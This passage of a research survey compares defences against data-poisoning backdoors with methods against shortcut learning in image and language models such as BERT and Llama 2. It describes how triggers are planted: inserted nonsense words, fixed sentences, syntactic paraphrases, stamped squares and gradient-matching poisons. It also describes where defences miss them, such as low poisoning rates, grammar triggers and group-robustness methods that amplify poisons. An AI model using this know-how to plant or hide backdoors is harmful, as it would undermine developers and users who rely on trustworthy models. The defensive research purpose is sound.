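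Other automatic methods assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the features a model should use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes one that groups training examples by the network's outputs early in training, when the network may already have learned the shortcut but little else. Another trains a small network and treats whatever that network learns as a possible shortcut. These methods don't need a list of cues, but a feature that is easy to learn can also be correct. For example, a large patch of fluid in the lungs is easier to see than a faint one, and a good model should use it.

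The survey also suggests that SCALE-UP, a method designed to find backdoor triggers, could find shortcuts. SCALE-UP checks whether a model's answer stays the same when all the pixel values are multiplied by a constant. It seems best suited to strong cues that dominate the answer, because a weak shortcut might not keep the answer the same.

These methods can all produce candidate shortcuts that nobody suspected, but a person still has to decide which ones are spurious. A radiologist can immediately recognize a metal token as spurious, but needs to know whether the model will be used before or after treatment to judge a chest tube.

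### What the rules on data quality require

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act address bias and data poisoning in high-risk systems but do not mention shortcuts or spurious correlations. Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for and address biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination. A marker that leads to wrong diagnoses could reasonably count as a bias that harms health. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. ISO/IEC 5259-2, an international standard for measuring data quality, covers characteristics such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness, but has no separate characteristic for shortcuts or poisoning. The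 invented dataset would do well on accuracy, completeness and class balance. Whether it counted as representative would depend on whether someone compared how often each clinic's marker appears with each diagnosis.

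## Experiments in which shortcut methods remove planted triggers

When checks on the data miss a misleading cue, a developer can still try to stop the model from learning it. Research on shortcuts offers two methods. One deletes training examples in which a simple feature predicts the label too well. The other lets a deliberately weak model learn the easy feature, so that the main model gains little by learning it too. Both assume that the cue is easier to learn than the task, but neither requires the developer to know the cue beforehand. Weight decay and input noise, which weakened rare links in the experiments with marked digits, don't specifically target easy cues.

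Several teams have adapted these methods to defend against backdoors. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether methods that work against shortcuts also work against triggers.

### Scoring every word against every label

He and colleagues borrowed a score that other researchers had used to find misleading words in ordinary datasets. For a word *a* and a label *y*, the score is

*z* = (*p*(*y*|*a*) − *p*(*y*)) / √(*p*(*y*)(1 − *p*(*y*))/*n*)

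where *p*(*y*|*a*) is the share of examples containing *a* that have the label *y*, *p*(*y*) is the share of all examples with that label, and *n* is the number of examples containing *a*. In an invented set of film reviews, half are negative. A nonsense word that occurs in 1,000 reviews, all of them negative, has a *z* of 31.6. The word "dull", in 200 reviews of which 90% are negative, has a *z* of 11.3. A word in only ten reviews, all negative, has a *z* of 3.2. A high score therefore requires both a one-sided link and many examples.

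The filter computes this score for every word and label, then deletes the training examples that contain any word whose score is about 18 standard deviations or more from the average. The remaining examples are used for ordinary training. The filter needs no trained model and no trusted clean data.

Some triggers have no fixed words, so He and colleagues also score grammatical patterns. A program breaks each sentence into nested phrases, and each path from the whole sentence down to a word's part of speech counts as a feature. Their default filter removes training examples with suspicious grammar, then those with suspicious words.

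They tested it on film reviews (SST-2), tweets that may be offensive (OLID), news stories in four categories (AG News) and sentence pairs for natural language inference (QNLI). The word attack inserted one, three or five nonsense words such as "cf" and "mb". The sentence attack inserted a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this movie". The grammar attack paraphrased each text so that it opened with a subordinate clause. Each attack altered 20% of the training examples and changed their labels to the target. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the language model BERT. The last column shows how often a clean model gives the target label to the same altered texts, through ordinary mistakes or because the alteration changed the meaning.

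| Dataset | Attack | No defence | After filtering | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | words | 100.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| SST-2 | sentence | 100.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| SST-2 | grammar | 95.9 | 29.7 | 16.9 |
| OLID | words | 99.9 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| OLID | sentence | 100.0 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| OLID | grammar | 99.9 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| AG News | words | 99.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| AG News | sentence | 99.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
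| AG News | grammar | 99.8 | 99.5 | 4.1 |
| QNLI | words | 100.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| QNLI | sentence | 100.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| QNLI | grammar | 99.1 | 19.1 | 3.9 |

Filtering brought the model to within about a percentage point of a clean one when the triggers were inserted words or sentences. The filtered model misclassified 59% of rewritten tweets, but the clean model did so just as often, so this rate doesn't show that filtering failed. Filtering did fail against the grammar attack on AG News, which it hardly affected.

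### Why triggers stood out, and what else the filter deleted

A trigger scores so high because the attacker put it into thousands of examples with a single label (20% of SST-2 is about 13,500 reviews). Few natural words are both that common and that strongly tied to one label. The trigger word doesn't have to be rare in ordinary text. When He and colleagues used common words as triggers, the filter still reduced the attack's success rate to 9.2% on SST-2 and 5.2% on QNLI.

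The word filter also caught at least 98.8% of the examples from the grammar attack on three of the four datasets, although that attack has no trigger word. The attack's paraphrases often begin with words like "if" or "when", so these words probably became linked to the target label.

Filtering can also delete clean examples, because natural features can cross the cut-off too. When the triggers in the film reviews were nonsense words, the word filter deleted almost no clean examples. When the trigger was "I watched this movie", it deleted 24.6% of them, probably because "this" and "movie" occur in many ordinary reviews. The default filter, which includes grammar, deleted between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and attack. Average accuracy barely fell, but these datasets are large and repetitive, and losing a third of a small medical dataset could do more harm.

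The filter doesn't distinguish misleading words from useful ones. "Dull" is good evidence of a negative review, and a filter strict enough to remove most natural shortcuts would probably remove many useful words too. He and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the cut-off at the scores of planted triggers, far above those of most natural features. They attribute the filter's success to triggers correlating with their labels much more strongly than benign features do. The same score therefore measures both backdoors and shortcuts, but the defence depends on the difference between their scores.

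This also means that a natural shortcut such as "nobody" could survive the filter. He and colleagues didn't use the datasets in which that word is a known shortcut. When they filtered untouched tweets, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.2%. They suggest that the filter's small gains on tweets may come from removing spurious correlations, but repeated runs varied by up to half a percentage point, so the 0.2-point gain could be chance.

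### The examples a filter misses

On AG News, the default filter missed 7.2% of the examples altered by the grammar attack. These roughly 1,550 texts made up 2.3% of the remaining data and were enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time. On SST-2, a competing filter removed more than 97% of the reviews altered by the sentence attack, but the attack still succeeded every time. A model can learn a backdoor from a modest number of examples, so a filter has to remove almost all the altered examples to prevent it.

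Some models learn a backdoor from fewer missed examples than others. Filtering QNLI should have left only about 100 examples altered by the grammar attack. The attack then succeeded 19.1% of the time against BERT but 60.3% of the time against RoBERTa, a later model of similar design trained on the same filtered data.

The defender must also score the right feature. When He and colleagues scored pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the word attack succeeded 100% of the time. The attack inserted its nonsense words at random positions, so each probably had different neighbours every time and no pair became common enough to stand out. A defender who scored only grammar would also have missed the word attack.

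Results were mixed at lower poisoning rates. When the grammar attack altered 1% of the SST-2 reviews, the word filter missed 17.1% of the altered reviews and the attack succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% without a defence. On QNLI at the same rate, the filter missed only 0.4% of the altered examples. The researchers didn't test rates below 1%. The score shrinks with the square root of the number of examples containing the trigger, so a trigger in a few dozen texts could fall below the cut-off even if all of them had the target label.

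### Letting a weak model learn the trigger

A defence that doesn't score features can avoid the problem of choosing them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, adapt the *product of experts*, a method that shortcut researchers had already used against cues nobody had identified. It trains two models together on the poisoned data. The weak one consists of only the first few layers of the main network, so it can learn simple cues but not much else. During training, the two models produce a joint answer:

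joint probabilities = softmax(log *p* + β log *b*)

Here *p* and *b* are the probabilities from the main model and the weak model, and β sets the weak model's influence. When β is 1, the formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. After training, the developer discards the weak model.

Suppose a poisoned review has the label "positive". The weak model has learned the trigger and gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, while the main model gives it 0.5. The joint probability is 0.99. The training update to the main model is proportional to the gap between the joint probability and 1, which here is 0.01. For a review without a trigger, the weak model might also give 0.5. The joint probability is then 0.5, so the update is fifty times as large. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the weak model can't predict.

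Dirty-label poisoning gives the poisoned examples wrong labels, so whatever the main model learns from them is harmful. The original method didn't have this problem, because in most shortcut datasets the examples with the easy cue still have the right label and the main model can safely learn from them. Liu and colleagues therefore add techniques for training on data with wrong labels. One, R-Drop, penalises a model for changing its answer when random parts of the network are switched off. Another gives less weight to examples on which the weak model is very confident.

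They also had to choose settings such as β without clean data or knowledge of the trigger. After a trial run, they treated examples as probably poisoned if the weak model was almost certain about them and the main model was doubtful, and as probably clean if the pattern was reversed. Good settings make the main model disagree with the labels of the probably poisoned examples and agree with the labels of the probably clean ones.

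The experiments used BERT on three text datasets. The word and sentence attacks each poisoned 5% of the data, while the grammar attack and a mixture of all three attacks each poisoned 20%. For AG News, the table gives the attack success rate followed by accuracy on ordinary text, both in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Product of experts | With R-Drop | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 99.95 / 94.47 | 1.00 / 89.76 | 0.91 / 94.87 | 0.70 / 94.49 |
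| Sentence | 100 / 94.42 | 0.42 / 91.83 | 0.82 / 92.51 | 0.67 / 94.49 |
| Grammar | 99.84 / 94.50 | 12.65 / 90.29 | 11.30 / 92.47 | 5.23 / 94.49 |
| Mixture | 99.89 / 94.13 | 9.67 / 89.79 | 10.07 / 90.75 | 2.05 / 94.49 |

The third column is the best evidence here that a method made for shortcuts can remove triggers, because it shows results without the extra treatment of wrong labels. The product of experts alone accounted for most of the drop in attack success, including against the grammar attack that had defeated He and colleagues' filter on this dataset at the same poisoning rate. It reduced ordinary accuracy, and the additional techniques recovered part or all of that loss, though none was consistently best. A version for the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 kept attack success below 10% on offensive tweets and below 20% on film reviews.

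### Keeping two networks apart

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, apply a similar idea to images but start from a causal diagram. An attacker stamps a trigger on an image and also changes its label. The attack is thus a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate even when neither affects the other. The hospital was a confounder in the same sense in the pneumonia data.

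If a developer knows the value of the confounder, statistics offers a standard correction:

P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *B*) × P(*B*)

The developer estimates the link between image *X* and label *Y* separately for each value of the confounder *B*, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how common that value is. A developer could do this with hospitals, which are recorded, but a defender has no record of which images the attacker altered.

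Zhang and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the confounder. They stop after about five passes through the poisoned data, when its loss on the poisoned images is nearly zero but it is still learning the clean ones. They then freeze it and train a second network to minimise

β*I*(*Z*; *X*) − *I*(*Z*; *Y*) + *I*(*Z*; *R*)

where *R* and *Z* are the internal representations of an image in the first and second networks. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The second network should retain little detail about the image, a lot about the label, and nothing that the first network has already learned. A weighting of the training examples pushes it in the same direction, and only the second network goes into use.

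The diagram describes dirty-label poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the original labels and uses them to choose images, so the arrow should run from label to attack. The method could still work against clean-label attacks, since in practice it depends on how early the network learns the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of around 1% across six attacks, with accuracy almost as high as that from training on clean data. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes this family of methods as promising against triggers made of meaningful content, such as an accessory or a background object. Defences that look for small, odd marks often miss these triggers.

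### A decoy branch that the developer deletes

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, build the weak model into the main network. They add a short branch that runs from the input directly to the final classifier, alongside the network's usual layers. They remove the branch after training, which ideally removes the backdoor too.

They first checked whether the branch learns triggers sooner. The training signal started out about equally strong in the short and main branches. Over the next six passes, the signal from clean images stayed balanced, but the signal from poisoned images became more than 20 times as strong in the short branch as in the main one with the *BadNets* attack, and more than 1,000 times as strong with two clean-label attacks. This is good evidence that models learn triggers early, even when the poisoned images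 have correct labels.

The main branch eventually learns the trigger too, so with the decoy branch alone, the average success rate over five attacks remained at 91%. Zhu and colleagues therefore add terms to the loss that push the two branches to represent images differently and make different predictions. Other terms keep the decoy branch on the course it took early in training and steer the main branch away from that course. With all these terms, the average fell to 0.5%.

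A further mechanism prevents useful knowledge from staying only in the decoy branch. For each image, the branch that is less certain of its answer gets more weight in the joint prediction, so the main branch can still learn an easy clean image that the decoy branch has already learned.

Zhu and colleagues also retested two older defences: Zhang and colleagues' method and *anti-backdoor learning*, which looks for examples whose loss falls unusually fast. The table gives attack success rates for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

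| Attack | No defence | Anti-backdoor learning | Zhang and colleagues | Decoy branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* mark | 100.00 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Blended pattern | 99.52 | 1.42 | 40.35 | 0.00 |
| Stripes, clean-label | 90.90 | 97.61 | 99.07 | 0.00 |
| Slight warping | 94.29 | 1.53 | 15.86 | 0.00 |
| DUBA, hard to see | 95.19 | 95.20 | 10.47 | 0.04 |

In the *BadNets* test, the decoy method also raised accuracy on ordinary images from 73.14% to 75.53%, but average accuracy over all five attacks fell from 75.2% to 74.4%. On ImageNet, the researchers fine-tuned vision transformers that had already learned the task. For the largest of these, with 10% of the data poisoned, attack success fell from 97.27% to 0.08% and accuracy rose from 81.55% to 81.79%. This is an easier test than training from scratch, because a network that already recognises the objects has little left to learn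 except the trigger.

The two older methods did well against the simple mark but failed against the clean-label stripes. This weakens the case for a shared defence, because clean-label attacks are the most like accidental shortcuts. But on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, the stripes succeeded only 5.6% of the time against anti-backdoor learning and 16.7% against Zhang and colleagues' method. Zhu and colleagues were also comparing their own method with rivals, and may have tuned theirs more carefully.

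How well the decoy branch works also depends on its size. The warping attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 1.3% of the time with the usual branch of two blocks, 81.7% with one block and 80.4% with three. A branch that is too small can't learn a complicated trigger. A larger one quickly becomes so confident that the weighting shifts the poisoned images to the main branch. The decoy branch trapped simple marks easily at every size. Zhu and colleagues give a rule for choosing the size from the main network's design, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure the attack success rate to check that the rule had worked.

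### An attack can fail while the answer stays wrong

A model that no longer gives the attacker's chosen answer may still give a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues examined a poisoned training image for which the decoy branch predicted the target class, as intended. The main branch was just as certain of a different wrong class. The loss terms had rewarded the main branch for disagreeing with the decoy branch, whichever other class it chose. The paper's two main measures, attack success and accuracy on unmarked images, don't count this kind of error.

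The difference matters more for accidental shortcuts. A developer who wants a model to recognise a duck in a forest gains nothing if the model stops answering "landbird" but picks another wrong label. Disagreeing with the shortcut is a sensible rule when the shortcut's answer is wrong, as in a dirty-label attack, but in Waterbirds the background usually gives the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues' per-class results may show this cost. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with their defence on poisoned data had 84.4% accuracy on unmarked images of the target class, compared with 90.8% for a clean model. No other class lost more than 2.8 points. Zhu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, and average accuracy is nearly unchanged, but an average can hide a weak group, as in shortcut research.

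### Unlearning easy examples or learning around them

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) shows how similar methods for backdoors and accidental shortcuts can be, and where they have to differ. Early in training, its algorithm pushes the loss on any example back up toward a threshold whenever it falls below. Poisoned examples still fall below the threshold because the model learns them so fast. The algorithm sets a small number of these aside and later trains the model to unlearn them.

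Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 shortcut method by Utama and colleagues that begins in much the same way. The table compares the two methods step by step.

| Step | Anti-backdoor learning | Utama and colleagues' shortcut method |
|---|---|---|
| Find what is easy to learn | train the model while holding losses near a threshold | briefly train a separate model on less than 1% of the data |
| Recognise an easy example | its loss falls below the threshold anyway | the separate model already predicts its label |
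| Act on it | set a few such examples aside as poisoned | keep the example in the training data |
| Train the final model | raise the loss on the examples set aside | learn what the separate model leaves unexplained |

The first two steps both assume that a misleading cue can be detected because it is easy to learn. The last two steps differ because of the labels. Unlearning a truck labelled "horse" is harmless, but the easy examples in Waterbirds would include correctly labelled waterbirds on water, and a model trained to unlearn those would get worse at recognising typical waterbirds. Anti-backdoor learning therefore can't simply be applied to shortcuts, while a product of experts can address both problems if the developer also deals with wrong labels.

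When Zhu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with no planted trigger, the undefended network was 91.2% accurate. Anti-backdoor learning reduced accuracy to 70.4% and Zhang and colleagues' method to 84.5%, while the decoy method left it at 90.4%. Zhu and colleagues explain that methods like anti-backdoor learning always treat some of the data as poisoned. On a clean dataset, the fastest-learned examples are probably just clear pictures of their class.

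### Natural shortcuts and weaker attacks

Liu and colleagues come closest to trying one method on both problems. They applied their defence to three text datasets without planted triggers and compared the accuracy with that of ordinary training. With R-Drop, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.8% on film reviews and from 83.5% to 85.1% on tweets, but fell from 94.5% to 94.4% on news. They argue that when there is no trigger, the defence's weak model absorbs natural shortcuts, which makes the main model more robust.

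The experiment doesn't test that argument, because the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts and probably contained the same misleading cues. The extra accuracy may also come from R-Drop, which helps with labels that were wrong from the start. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for similar gains on poisoned tweets.

A direct test would use a dataset with a known natural shortcut, plant a trigger in some of the examples, and train one model with the defence. Attack success would show whether the trigger still worked, and worst-group accuracy would show whether the model still relied on the shortcut. The defence should use the same settings for the trigger and the shortcut, because a weak model just large enough to learn a nonsense word might be too small to learn a background or a writing style.

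Most of the attacks in these experiments poisoned a large share of the data. Liu and colleagues poisoned at least 5%, Zhu and colleagues 10% by default, and He and colleagues usually 20%. A high rate makes a trigger easier to count and faster to learn, which helps all of these defences. Zhu and colleagues also tried poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. Their method still blocked most of the backdoor, but ordinary accuracy was lower with two of the attacks because the weaker trigger was harder to distinguish from easy clean features. Many accidental cues would be even weaker than the triggers in this 1% test.

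An attacker who knows that defenders look for fast learning can try to make the trigger slower to learn. Zhu and colleagues tested their defence against three attackers who knew how it worked. One tried to keep the model uncertain about the poisoned images, and another tried to keep the trigger out of the decoy branch. None succeeded more than 1.9% of the time. But these attackers had prepared their triggers on a model of their own, and the slower learning didn't carry over when the defender trained a new one. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the defence works against a poison that stays hard to learn in whatever model the defender trains.

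## Experiments in which shortcut and poisoning defences conflict

The product of experts and the decoy branch stopped backdoors because a weak model learned the trigger before the main model did. Some other shortcut methods train a first model, then train the final model with more emphasis on the examples the first one got wrong. If the first model hasn't learned the trigger, those examples include the attacker's poisoned ones. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that two group robustness methods strengthened poisoning attacks in this way. It also reports that a defence against poisoning deleted many of the rare examples that such methods try to protect.

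### Finding the examples that a model neglects

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), a group robustness method from Sagawa and colleagues, needs a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice and GEORGE are designed to work without those labels.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-step method based on the observation that a model with limited capacity fits the examples that agree with a shortcut and misclassifies many that contradict it.

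1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop early. Collect every training example that it misclassifies in an error set, *E*.
2. Train a final model to minimise λ × (total loss on *E*) + (total loss on all other examples).

In practice, each example in *E* appears λ times in every pass through the data and every other example appears once. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used all the group labels, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. The starting figures are higher than those from Sagawa and colleagues' standard training because Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy.

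The error set is imprecise. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Which examples it included from each group hardly mattered, since replacing each one with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

Just Train Twice still needs some group labels, on a validation set that the developer uses to choose the settings. When the researchers chose settings for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%. A validation set of 119 labelled images was enough to avoid such low accuracy.

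GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), trains an ordinary model, clusters the images of each class by their internal representations in that model, and then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. It raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 22 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Even a small cluster can strongly influence the final model if its loss is high.

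### Three attacks on 1% or 2% of the data

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested both methods on poisoned versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, using networks pretrained on ImageNet and repeating each experiment three times.

Their dirty-label backdoor uses a white square, 25 pixels wide, near the bottom-right corner. On Waterbirds, the attacker stamps it on photos of landbirds on land and labels them "waterbird". On CelebA, the attacker stamps it on photos of men without blond hair and labels them "blond". The poisoning rate is 1%.

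The subpopulation attack adds mislabelled examples from one large group, amounting to 2% of the data, to ruin the model's accuracy on that group. It uses no trigger.

Gradient matching is a clean-label attack that targets particular test images, five in the main experiments. A *gradient* indicates how the model's parameters would have to change to reduce the loss on an example. The attacker slightly alters 1% of the training images so that their gradients resemble the gradient of a target image with the wrong label. Training on the altered images then pushes the model towards misclassifying the target, without the attacker having to mark it.

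The stamped landbirds have the label "waterbird" and a land background, as do the 56 real waterbirds on land. A method that uses only labels and backgrounds therefore treats the stamped landbirds as part of the smallest group.

### What the first model selects

The table gives the percentage of each group in the error set of Just Train Twice or in GEORGE's smallest cluster. The large groups are every group except the smallest and, on Waterbirds, exclude landbirds on water as well.

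| Method | Dataset | Attack | Poisons | Smallest group | Landbirds on water | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | backdoor | 98.5 | 94.6 | 36.9 | 5.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | subpopulation | 98.2 | 94.6 | 38.7 | 4.8 |
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | gradient matching | 100.0 | 96.2 | 35.3 | 5.4 |
| Just Train Twice | CelebA | backdoor | 99.9 | 96.7 | – | 9.8 |
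| GEORGE | Waterbirds | backdoor | 98.5 | 93.4 | – | 12.5 |

Both methods selected poisons at least as readily as the examples they were looking for.

The group sizes imply that poisons make up about 12% of the selected set for the backdoor on Waterbirds, compared with 1% of the training set. The selected set contains about 396 images: 228 from the large groups (5.0% of 4,555), 68 of the 184 landbirds on water, 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land and 47 of the roughly 48 poisons. Just Train Twice shows the final model each selected image 100 times per pass, which raises the poisoned share of the images it trains on from 1% to about 11%.

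The result for gradient matching is less informative because the researchers made those poisons from waterbirds on land. A 1% attack needs about 48 of the 56 such images, so a method that selects waterbirds on land would have selected most of them even if they had not been poisoned.

In another test, the poisons were much easier to separate from clean examples. On three datasets from Spawrious, a benchmark with controlled spurious correlations, Just Train Twice selected 97% to 100% of the poisons but no more than 10% of any clean group. A developer who inspected these error sets might notice the attack, but Just Train Twice doesn't include an inspection.

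### How much the attacker gains

To test whether selecting the poisons caused the attacks to succeed, the researchers changed the selected set between the two steps. In the ideal case, they removed every poison from the selected set but kept the poisons in the ordinary training data. In the worst case, they put every poison into the selected set. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with worst-group accuracy in the last column.

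| Method, dataset and attack | Ideal case | Method as designed | Worst case | Worst-group accuracy, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.5 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 78.0 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 0.8 | 31.4 | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 76.1 |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA, backdoor | 0.3 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 79.3 |
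| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.4 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 77.3 |

For the subpopulation attack, success means the relative drop in accuracy on the attacked group. For gradient matching, it means the share of target images that the model gets wrong.

The controls are convincing for the backdoors and the subpopulation attack, because only the presence of the poisons in the selected set changed. For gradient matching, the difference is a single target image in one of three runs. A version with 100 targets gave 8.6% and 5.6%, a clearer but still small effect.

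The ideal case, however, differs from ordinary training because it repeats the other selected images 100 times and shows each poisoned image once. On Waterbirds, only about 0.12% of the images shown in training are therefore poisoned. The jump from 0.3% to 97.7% on CelebA compares a diluted trigger with an amplified one, so it doesn't mean that the backdoor would have failed against a developer who used no group robustness method.

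The paper compares Just Train Twice directly with ordinary training only for the subpopulation attack on CelebA. The table gives percentages.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, Just Train Twice | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 43.3 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 41.1 | 83.3 |
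| 1 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 45.0 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 46.8 | 45.6 | 48.2 |

Here the method turned a harmless attack into a harmful one. At 1%, a developer might still accept the trade-off, since worst-group accuracy was 33 points higher than with ordinary training. At 2%, almost all of that gain disappeared. Another group robustness method, AFR, raised the success rate of a 1% subpopulation attack from 5.3% to 14.4%.

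The backdoor results held up when the researchers changed the set-up, but varied widely in size. With a larger network, the Waterbirds backdoor succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% in the ideal case. At a poisoning rate of 0.4% it succeeded only 3.5% of the time. At 2% it succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46 points across the three runs. Repeating the selected images 20 times instead of 100 raised attack success from 20.4% to 66.6%, so more repetition doesn't always help the attacker. The researchers call this result surprising and don't explain it.

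An attacker doesn't need to know which groups are rare. On CelebA, the researchers simulated an attacker who stamped images chosen at random from a whole class, and the backdoor still succeeded at least 90.7% of the time. They didn't test other selection methods, but they plausibly expect similar problems in those that select examples on which several models disagree, or on which one model's answer changes when parts of it are switched off. Such examples also tend to be hard to learn.

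### A poisoning defence that deletes minority examples

The conflict also occurs in the opposite direction. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) propose EPIc, a defence against attacks such as gradient matching, in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. They found that only some poisons are responsible for an attack's success. When they trained a network from scratch, 8% of the poisons were enough for the attack to succeed, compared with about 90% when they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network.

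An effective poison has to match the gradient of a target from another class, and each poison starts from a different image. Early in training, its gradient therefore moves away from those of its own class without coming close to those of the other poisons. To find these isolated examples, EPIc picks a set of representatives within each class and assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative that has no other examples assigned to it, and repeats the procedure as training continues.

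An image of a waterbird on land can also have an unusual gradient, because most other waterbirds have water behind them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that EPIc generally removed the smallest group at about the same rate as the poisons, and eventually removed most of both. It removed far fewer images from the large groups. To measure the harm, they compared EPIc with a version that could not remove minority images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

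| Dataset | Attack | EPIc, minority images protected | EPIc as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | backdoor | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Waterbirds | subpopulation | 59.1 | 55.3 |
| Waterbirds | gradient matching | 50.2 | 43.5 |
| CelebA, 10% of images | backdoor | 54.8 | 40.5 |

Average accuracy hid the loss because it stayed near 94% or 95% with the defence as designed. But the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that Just Train Twice amplifies poisons. On Waterbirds, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The drop from 55% to 41% was measured on a tenth of CelebA, and on the full dataset worst-group accuracy fell only from 45.9% to 43.6%. EPIc may do less damage when a rare group contains enough images to form its own cluster.

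The researchers found larger losses in *federated learning*, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. The server normally averages the changes. To limit the influence of a malicious user, it can instead take the median change for each parameter, or discard the two highest and two lowest values before averaging (a trimmed mean). SparseFed, a third defence, updates only a small share of the parameters, less than 5% in these experiments. Ten of the 100 users took part in each round.

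| Defence | Fall in worst-group accuracy (points) | Fall in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.7 | −0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.7 | 10.6 |
| SparseFed | 45.4 | 11.0 |
| SparseFed with momentum | 42.7 | 19.0 |
| SparseFed with momentum, rare groups held by 10% of users | 55.1 | 12.3 |

The median gives the clearest result because it did not reduce average accuracy. If two users in a round have pictures of waterbirds on land, their updates from those pictures will rarely be the median of the ten users' updates. The other defences also made the model less accurate overall, which accounts for part of their effect on the worst group. Their results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 28 points.

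### Running both methods together

The researchers then tried to get both kinds of protection by running EPIc first and preventing Just Train Twice from repeating any image EPIc had flagged. EPIc flags more images the longer it runs, so they stopped it at three points. The table gives the results, in percent, for the Waterbirds backdoor.

| EPIc | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
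| not used | 78.0 | 20.4 |
| stopped after 3 passes | 76.5 | 14.8 |
| stopped after 5 passes | 73.4 | 6.7 |
| stopped after 7 passes | 42.3 | 0.9 |
| flags exactly the poisons | 81.4 | 0.5 |

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues regard the attempt as a failure because pushing attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. Stopping after five passes cut attack success by two-thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by about five points, which looks like a reasonable compromise. However, a real developer can't measure the success of an unknown attack, and so can't tell that five passes is the right place to stop. Two more passes lowered worst-group accuracy by another 31 points, to well below the 72.6% that ordinary training reached on clean data in the original tests of Just Train Twice.

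STRIP, a defence that examines each input once the trained model is in use, did no better. It changes the input in several ways and flags it if the model remains unusually confident, as a backdoored model tends to do when a trigger is present. On a model trained with Just Train Twice, no threshold flagged the stamped images without also flagging clean ones. The researchers suspect that the strong penalty on large parameters, which Just Train Twice needs, gives the model low confidence on every input.

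### What the impossibility theorem covers

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a method that selects examples by their loss can't select a minority group without also selecting poisons. The theorem concerns a task with two labels and one misleading feature, present or absent, which makes four groups. The attacker takes examples from the group on which the first model does best and reverses their labels, without adding a trigger.

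Suppose the first model gives landbirds on land an average probability of 0.97 for the correct label. When the attacker relabels some of them "waterbird", their average probability for the new label is 0.03. If every clean group has an average above 0.03, the poisoned examples have the lowest average.

A further step extends this from averages to individual examples. Let μ_c be the average probability for a clean group and μ_p the average for the poisons. The theorem assumes that the probabilities for the two sets are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ. If

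σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2

then a random clean example has a lower loss than a random poison with probability greater than 1 − ε. This is a demanding condition. If μ_c is 0.30, μ_p is 0.03 and ε is 0.1, then σ can be at most about 0.03. A group of difficult photographs would normally vary much more than that, because the model gets some of them right and others badly wrong.

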